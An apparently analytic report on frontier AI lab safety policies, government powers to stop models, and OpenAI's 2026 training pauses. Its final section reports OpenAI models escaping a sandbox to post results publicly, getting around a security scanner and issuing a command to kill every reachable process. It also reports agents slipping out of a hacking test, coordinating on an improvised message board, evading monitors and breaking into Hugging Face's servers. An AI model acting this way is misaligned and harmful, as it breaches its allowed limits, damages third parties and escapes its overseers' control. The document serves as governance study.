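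Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, as described in the LessWrong comparison, required a response plan for any model that reached an alert threshold. The plan went to an internal body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, for approval. Version 3.1 added a governance section. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside reviewer considered the update an improvement overall but found the new section thin and thought the framework still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Meta published its new framework together with a safety report on its Muse Spark model, as announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), so readers could compare the rules with at least one application of them.

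### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, obliged it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Later versions made the promise more detailed. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if it was far enough below the policy's thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place.

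Version 3.0 replaced this rule on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now has one list of measures that it plans to take whatever other companies do, and another of measures that it thinks the whole industry needs, which it does not promise to follow alone. The lists differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer at that threshold be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by the strongest states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security, keep complete logs of its critical AI development work, systematically test its models' alignment, and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. It could complete all of this substantial work and still fall short of its recommendation.

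Its main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful labs stopped and others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. The timing fits a cynical reading, that the company dropped the rule just as it was about to restrict the company, but it also fits the answer Anthropic could give, that the rule was already failing because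 it depended on a measurement nobody could make reliably.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. He still considers it a broken promise, because people had relied on the commitment, and he expects it to make trust harder to build between labs and with governments. In a second post, he also objects to the substance of the new policy. He argues that Anthropic presents its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep the risk low, so by its own account anything less is not enough.

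Anthropic can reply that the risk would not stay low either if it stopped while its rivals continued. That is a good answer when careless rivals are close behind, but a poor one when Anthropic is well ahead. Mowshowitz cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company doesn't meet its own proposed rules at least while it leads.

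Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the dropped commitment in a longer list of complaints in October. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded with a list of decisions that had hurt the company, including its strict filters on biological questions and its support for California's AI transparency law. These examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but they don't let other people know beforehand when the company would stop, as the old commitment did.

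### How a rival's position enters the decision

Version 3.4 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what other labs are doing. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards or delay until it can. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

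These conditions resemble the earlier calculation, in which delay raised the total risk once a careless rival was likely enough to overtake. Anthropic promises to wait when it is very unlikely to be overtaken, or when being overtaken would do little harm because its rivals are careful too, but it makes no promise when careless rivals are close behind. The calculation also favoured delay at intermediate odds of being overtaken. A company that has to wait only when there is clear evidence that competition poses little danger will therefore have no duty to wait in many cases where waiting would help.

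Those cases may be the most common, since Amodei says the leading US labs are close together. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead", and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. Since April the policy has made clear that the company may also pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but this wording doesn't commit it to pausing.

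OpenAI's rule works in the opposite direction. Its safeguards apply by default, but it may "adjust" them if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as reported in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

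Outsiders can check OpenAI's trigger more easily than Anthropic's, because a release is public, whereas Anthropic has to predict what competitors are building in secret. Under either rule, labs could weaken their safeguards one after another. One lab's careless release allows a second to loosen its safeguards a little, and a third can then cite the second to justify doing the same. Each lab might sincerely believe that its own change added almost no danger. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would slow this process if labs can compare one another's safeguards accurately.

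Anthropic relies on disclosure and extra approval. If it concludes that the industry's models pose a high risk and continues partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and report its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. A company that did this honestly would be announcing that its industry was dangerous and that it intended to continue, which might put more pressure on legislators than a quiet pause would.

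### Safety cases before training continues

Most of these policies set a threshold and let a lab proceed with a model that stays below it. OpenAI proposed a stricter starting point on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants labs to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

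A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For an RL run, the main claim might be that the model can't do serious harm outside the lab while it trains. That could depend on three smaller claims: the model can't reach the internet, monitors would notice an attempt, and engineers understand why earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already collects some of the evidence needed for the first by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

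Under a threshold policy, a weak or inconclusive test tends to let work continue, because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Under the proposal, a lab needs a safety case to continue, so the same test counts against continuing because it leaves a gap in the argument. The word "continue" also matters because a model acquires new skills during an RL run, and an argument about what it could do in the first week may be out of date by the fourth.

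OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought a lab that fully carried it out would be far ahead of current practice. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

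Much depends on who decides whether a safety case is good enough. In nuclear power, the operator writes the case and a regulator can reject it. An AI lab that both writes and judges its own case has a reason to approve it when a costly training run depends on the result. Anthropic's policy raises the same problem, since it too now calls for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards. The company warns that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

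### How far the policies bind

One test of a written rule is whether anyone could tell that a lab had broken it. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It could identify the breach because the policy then required tests every three months. The company would find it much harder to tell whether one of its arguments fell just short of "strong". But a precise deadline can also lead to worse testing. By Anthropic's account, the delay did no harm and gave its testers time to do better work, and the company then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged rushed tests.

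Independent readers mostly find the current texts loose. Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic found version 2 more sensibly structured than before and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the framework generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so the critic didn't consider it much of a commitment. Both writers are assessing the text, and a lab that takes safety seriously could behave well under a vague policy.

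Anthropic still sets some specific, dated goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February it set a goal of matching, by January 2027, everything that outside participants in its bug bounties could find when trying to get around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed this goal in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Outsiders can check whether the framework appears on time. But Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments, and missing one would not oblige it to stop anything.

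The labs can also change their rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some added checks, such as the trust's right to request an outside review. The July version weakened a check by reducing access to the unredacted Risk Reports. All regular-clearance employees could previously read them, and now the company must show them to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The published change log lets outsiders notice such changes but not prevent them.

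Some labs have written a second document to satisfy the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the company's approach to its duties under California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says that its voluntary framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. A regulator can more easily hold a lab to the legal document than to the voluntary one. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent legal document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

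Even a precise policy is only a promise, and a lab may hold back for reasons that have little to do with it. For example, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pretraining in November after raising the standards it wanted to meet before training its next model. Version 3.4 of its policy doesn't appear to have required the delay, and a reader could not have predicted it from the policy. Outsiders also mostly have to take a lab's word that it follows its policy. Anthropic has promised to have outside reviewers check its compliance about once a year, but they will examine whether it followed its main procedures, not whether it made the right decisions.

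## What the law lets governments stop, and how much evidence is asked for

A lab that departs from its own policy answers mainly to its own board. A government can force a lab to stop, but only if it has the legal power to do so. In December 2026, most AI laws gave governments information about models, and the few powers to stop something applied mainly to the release of models.

| Measure | What a government can do | Stage | What sets it off |
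|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Examine a model early, if the developer agrees | Before release | Result of a classified cyber test |
| US export controls | Require a licence before any foreign person gets access | Release and internal use | Officials see an unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing enforceable | Training and deployment | No set trigger |
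| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Demand reports and seek fines | Mostly release | Size of the model and developer; serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Release | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate |
| China's generative AI rules | Require a security assessment; suspend a service | Release to the public | Launch of a public service, or a breach of the rules |

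### Early access under the June order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the main federal procedure for new models. It told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes this as access before general release, but under the order's wording officials would see a model earlier, before the trusted partners do.

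Trump's executive order rules out using this procedure to create a mandatory licence or permit, so nobody can use it to refuse a release. He had postponed a broader version of the order on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The public doesn't know what result makes a model "covered". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework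 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An outside researcher with a worrying result therefore can't tell whether it is relevant to the government's decision.

The US government can gather evidence through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* adds that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would normally block. But these are agreements between CAISI and the labs, and a bad result doesn't oblige a lab to do anything.

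### Stopping a model with an export licence

Commerce used a different power, export controls, when it forced Anthropic's two models offline in June. These controls let the department require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the country or reach a foreign national inside it. Most are published rules that apply to every company, but the department can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular items.

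In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence where it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

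Commerce stretched both grounds in the letter. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. It also used a ground tied to particular countries to restrict every foreign person. Congress was already considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the letter annulled, so a court may narrow the power.

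The government can keep the evidence behind such a letter to itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and when a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The procedure is fast because it omits the steps at which others would have to check the evidence, which is an advantage if the danger is real but a serious weakness if the first report is mistaken.

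The power also makes the June order less voluntary than it looks. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. OpenAI described its limits on GPT-5.6 as a response to a government request. But Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that officials had forced the delay after finding capabilities like those that had led to the action against Anthropic. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company that has just seen a rival lose its best products has good reason to agree to a request.

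No federal statute was written to stop a training run at an American lab. The June letter at most slowed Anthropic's internal work as a side effect. Washington has more control over training abroad because it controls the chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents large amounts of computing to companies based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

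The legal basis is uncertain here too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the export control bureau had previously told companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had lobbied for a statute to change that.

The November rule also removed the only published US control on the weights of AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration issued that control in January 2025. It required a licence to export unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains. The Trump administration never enforced it. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company could calculate whether it had crossed the threshold, which Anthropic could not have done before receiving its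 letter.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

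Unlike the June order, the accord covers training, but it doesn't specify what finding should make a company stop. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar models without either company breaking its promise. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that they "will aim" to hold a first board review by the same January date. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

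Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December, but members had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them. It is the only one of the three bills that would give the government direct control over the pace of development. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency stop orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

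The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive, but its reporting rules are more demanding than they first appear. The July version would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). It would also make them report "critical safety incidents", which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* defines as theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control of a model, a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, or actual harm from such a risk. Three of these four require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Regulators would therefore hear about near misses, which are far more common than disasters and much better to learn from. A revised version would add audits of recursive self-improvement and override only weaker state laws, according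 to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Giving testers a formal role doesn't guarantee them any influence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require CAISI to test each model before release but let the developer release it if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI were understaffed and missed the deadline, it couldn't hold back even a worrying model. It also couldn't block a model if it finished testing in time.

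The bills' prospects improved when the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Trump remains president, though, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. The bargaining also covers whether federal law would override state AI laws. A Senate draft from September would do so, and would also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three newer bills would override stricter state rules.

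### State, European and Chinese powers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law lets an official hold back a model because its test results look dangerous. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and the original FRONTIER Act would have replaced all three state laws with federal rules.

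The EU's AI Act (2024) contains a much clearer power to remove a model. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belong in this category. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of such a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine a provider that ignores the request.

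The European Commission can act before harm occurs, but it needs more evidence than an unsupported warning. Its main limitation is that it deals with models on the European market. The EU AI Act gives it no express power to halt a training run, inside or outside Europe.

China's interim rules on generative AI (2023) also regulate release. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Research that a company doesn't offer to the public is exempt. The rules mainly cover the content that models produce, so a lab could train a model with dangerous abilities without needing approval under them.

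The UK had no frontier AI statute by the autumn of 2026, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the labs. The UK government has reportedly pushed for a compact among the G20 countries, and the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks could make labs less reluctant to wait by easing their fear of being overtaken. But talks can't stop a model by themselves, because each government would still need legal power at home to carry out what it agreed, and most have no such power over training runs.

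### How much proof to require

Legislators creating such a power must decide what evidence should trigger it. Some researchers and politicians want governments to wait for demonstrated harm, or at least solid evidence of risk, before making binding rules. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless, because there are no past data to check them against. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect and criticise these views in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

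Critics sometimes underrate the case for waiting for evidence. A government that acts on speculation has no obvious limit on what it restricts, since people can imagine any number of disasters. Strict rules are also hard to repeal, and they may protect large companies that can afford to comply.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample, partly because of who produces it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. The 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry affiliations, including one who was a vice president at Meta.

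Another part comes from what is easy to measure. Testers can readily check whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group of people, and developers can train it not to. Subtler bias in the model's associations is harder to detect and often survives the training. Some tests don't measure what their names suggest. One review found that many harmlessness benchmarks mainly reflected a model's general ability. Rare disasters are the hardest to measure beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission, after nine successes had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

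These examples show that the evidence is incomplete, but not that the hidden part is worse. Labs have published alarming findings about their own models, and a company may even gain from a reputation for building something powerful. Many systems that have performed well so far also continue to do so. An undisclosed affiliation is a reason to read an article more sceptically, but its argument may still be right. The critics' strongest argument is the narrower one that a legislator can infer very little about the risk from a lack of evidence if only the labs can run the relevant tests and no law requires them to do so or to publish the results.

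The International AI Safety Report (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, calls the choice between acting early and waiting for stronger evidence an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but a sudden jump in capabilities could leave governments that wait unprepared. The report doesn't say whether acting too early or too late is worse, and the answer depends on the measure. A needless reporting duty wastes some staff time and is easy to repeal, while a needless ban could delay medical or economic progress by years.

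Both camps therefore support policies that generate evidence. The 2024 article called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role and that its milestones were too vague to guide anyone. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani and colleagues, went further, proposing incentives for testing before release, more transparency and legal protection for outside researchers. Some bills in Congress take this approach. One would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems carry out AI research themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Another, described in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, would require companies to keep forensic records of failures. The remaining disagreement is about measures that stop a company from doing something.

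### The veto of SB 1047

California had to choose between these positions over SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, developers would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. Few other proposals would have imposed duties so early in a model's development. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill would also have required outside audits and let the attorney general sue.

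Eight members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. That was true, but a law meant to prevent mass casualties is of limited use if it has to wait for them to happen. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, but he set a lower standard of evidence. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted by Casper and colleagues), and in particular for an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also objected that the bill judged models by size and cost, so it could miss a small model put to a dangerous use.

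Much of the evidence Newsom wanted was inside the companies that the bill would have regulated. The bill's audits and incident reports would have begun to bring some of it out, so Casper and colleagues have the better argument on this part of the bill. The evidence was a weaker basis for the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, because nobody had a reliable way to measure that risk. Anthropic was still struggling with its own thresholds in 2026. Newsom had to accept or reject the bill as a whole, so the problem with the ban partly defends his veto.

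Newsom asked a group of experts to study the question, and their June 2025 report recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation. SB 53 followed in September. It kept the earlier bill's disclosure and incident reports but dropped the duties before training, the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on unreasonable risk. It also kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though Newsom had criticised using size to pick out dangerous models. No new evidence of catastrophe had persuaded him in the meantime, but the new law needed less proof because it restricted companies much less.

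The delay meant about a year without reporting, since SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025. Nobody can say whether that bill's stricter duties would have prevented any of the 2026 incidents. Under SB 53, the office that receives incident reports can't order a company to stop, and the law doesn't specify what evidence would justify such an order.

Anthropic has proposed a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Department could stop a model only after persuading a federal judge that it would foreseeably and imminently cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to help define the risks that developers must assess and report.

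## How OpenAI decided to pause training and hold back a model in 2026

Congress has never passed a law for stopping a training run, so in 2026 the lab training a model usually decided whether to stop. By the end of September, OpenAI had decided five times to stop or hold back work. Its own documents cover four of these decisions, and press reports are the main source for the fifth.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
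|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a long-running model | Incidents during internal use | Employees' access | Not disclosed | Tests of new safeguards on past failures |
| Pausing training after the Hugging Face attack | An incident, plus early signs of Astra's hacking ability | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest planned run | Stronger security and monitoring |
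| Restricting Astra | A forecast of capability, which tests later confirmed | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | 7 August to 3 September | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| The September pause | An incident | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | About six to 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs and a search for further gaps |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests, according to press reports | A public release planned for October | No end date reported at the time | Not reported |

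### The suspended internal model

The earliest case involved a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods, and which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. A limited group inside the company used it under monitoring. In one test, the model was told to post results only to an internal Slack channel. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another test, the model got around a security scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests had not caught such failures.

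OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. To decide whether to restore access, staff replayed a small set of past failures with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have tried to shut down every process the model could reach if it had not timed out.

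A replay of known failures is modest evidence, because it can't reveal how the model might fail next. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access, which is somewhat more reassuring. It gave no dates for the suspension, so outsiders can't tell how long employees kept using the model after the first incident. The suspension also came too late to stop other researchers from seeing the results that the model had posted, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited them.

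OpenAI published this account on 20 July and presented the suspension as a success for limited, monitored use. The same day, its security staff discovered a much worse failure in tests that its best monitors did not cover.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was testing agents, which are copies of a model that act through software tools, on a hacking test called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. They ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release, and some of it to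 GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports as a main finding that agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to spend on it.

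The first warnings came weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board where agents were exchanging notes, and saw other agents reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and they also noticed the message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

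On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared software service. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or did not see its significance, although responders had described it eight days earlier.

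Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Another alert, on 19 July, prompted an investigation that linked the two events the next day. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, told Hugging Face, and made the connection public on 21 July. It had taken about eight weeks from the first observation, 23 days from the June alert and nine days from the start of the break-in.

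These delays happened mainly because the evidence did not reach people who could interpret it. Staff treated the July outage as a fault in a piece of software and repaired it. Working out why the agents were attacking the software was a job for alignment researchers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded less in its technical report, which says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, than in its blog post of the same day, which says that they "should have".

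OpenAI already had programs that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors knowing what had happened. An alert would also have helped only if the person who received it stopped the run, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

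### The two-week pause

OpenAI first restricted the activities closest to the incident. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that might reach the internet, then restored these uses one at a time. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A company that wants to stop a model may need more than a week to find every running copy.

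The wider pause covered RL training of the latest models intended for release and lasted two weeks. During that time, staff strengthened the research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer because it wanted evidence from smaller runs that the models were behaving as intended. OpenAI announced this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended.

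Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI did not report stopping pretraining. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many or for how long. It also gave alignment and safety work priority in the move to the more secure computing environments.

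The big run restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements for it were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the delayed runs were for future versions of Astra, so the delay mainly affected models after the one about to go on sale. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

Outsiders know what OpenAI did during the two-week pause, but not the exact dates, who ordered it, or whether OpenAI chose the length in advance or waited until the systems passed a particular test. They also can't tell how much the largest run was delayed, because OpenAI had not published its planned start date.

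### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI also slowed down because of Astra, its next flagship model, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The evidence was still preliminary, but OpenAI immediately applied its strictest security rules to all work with the model. A significant share of that work had to wait until engineers had moved it to systems that met the rules.

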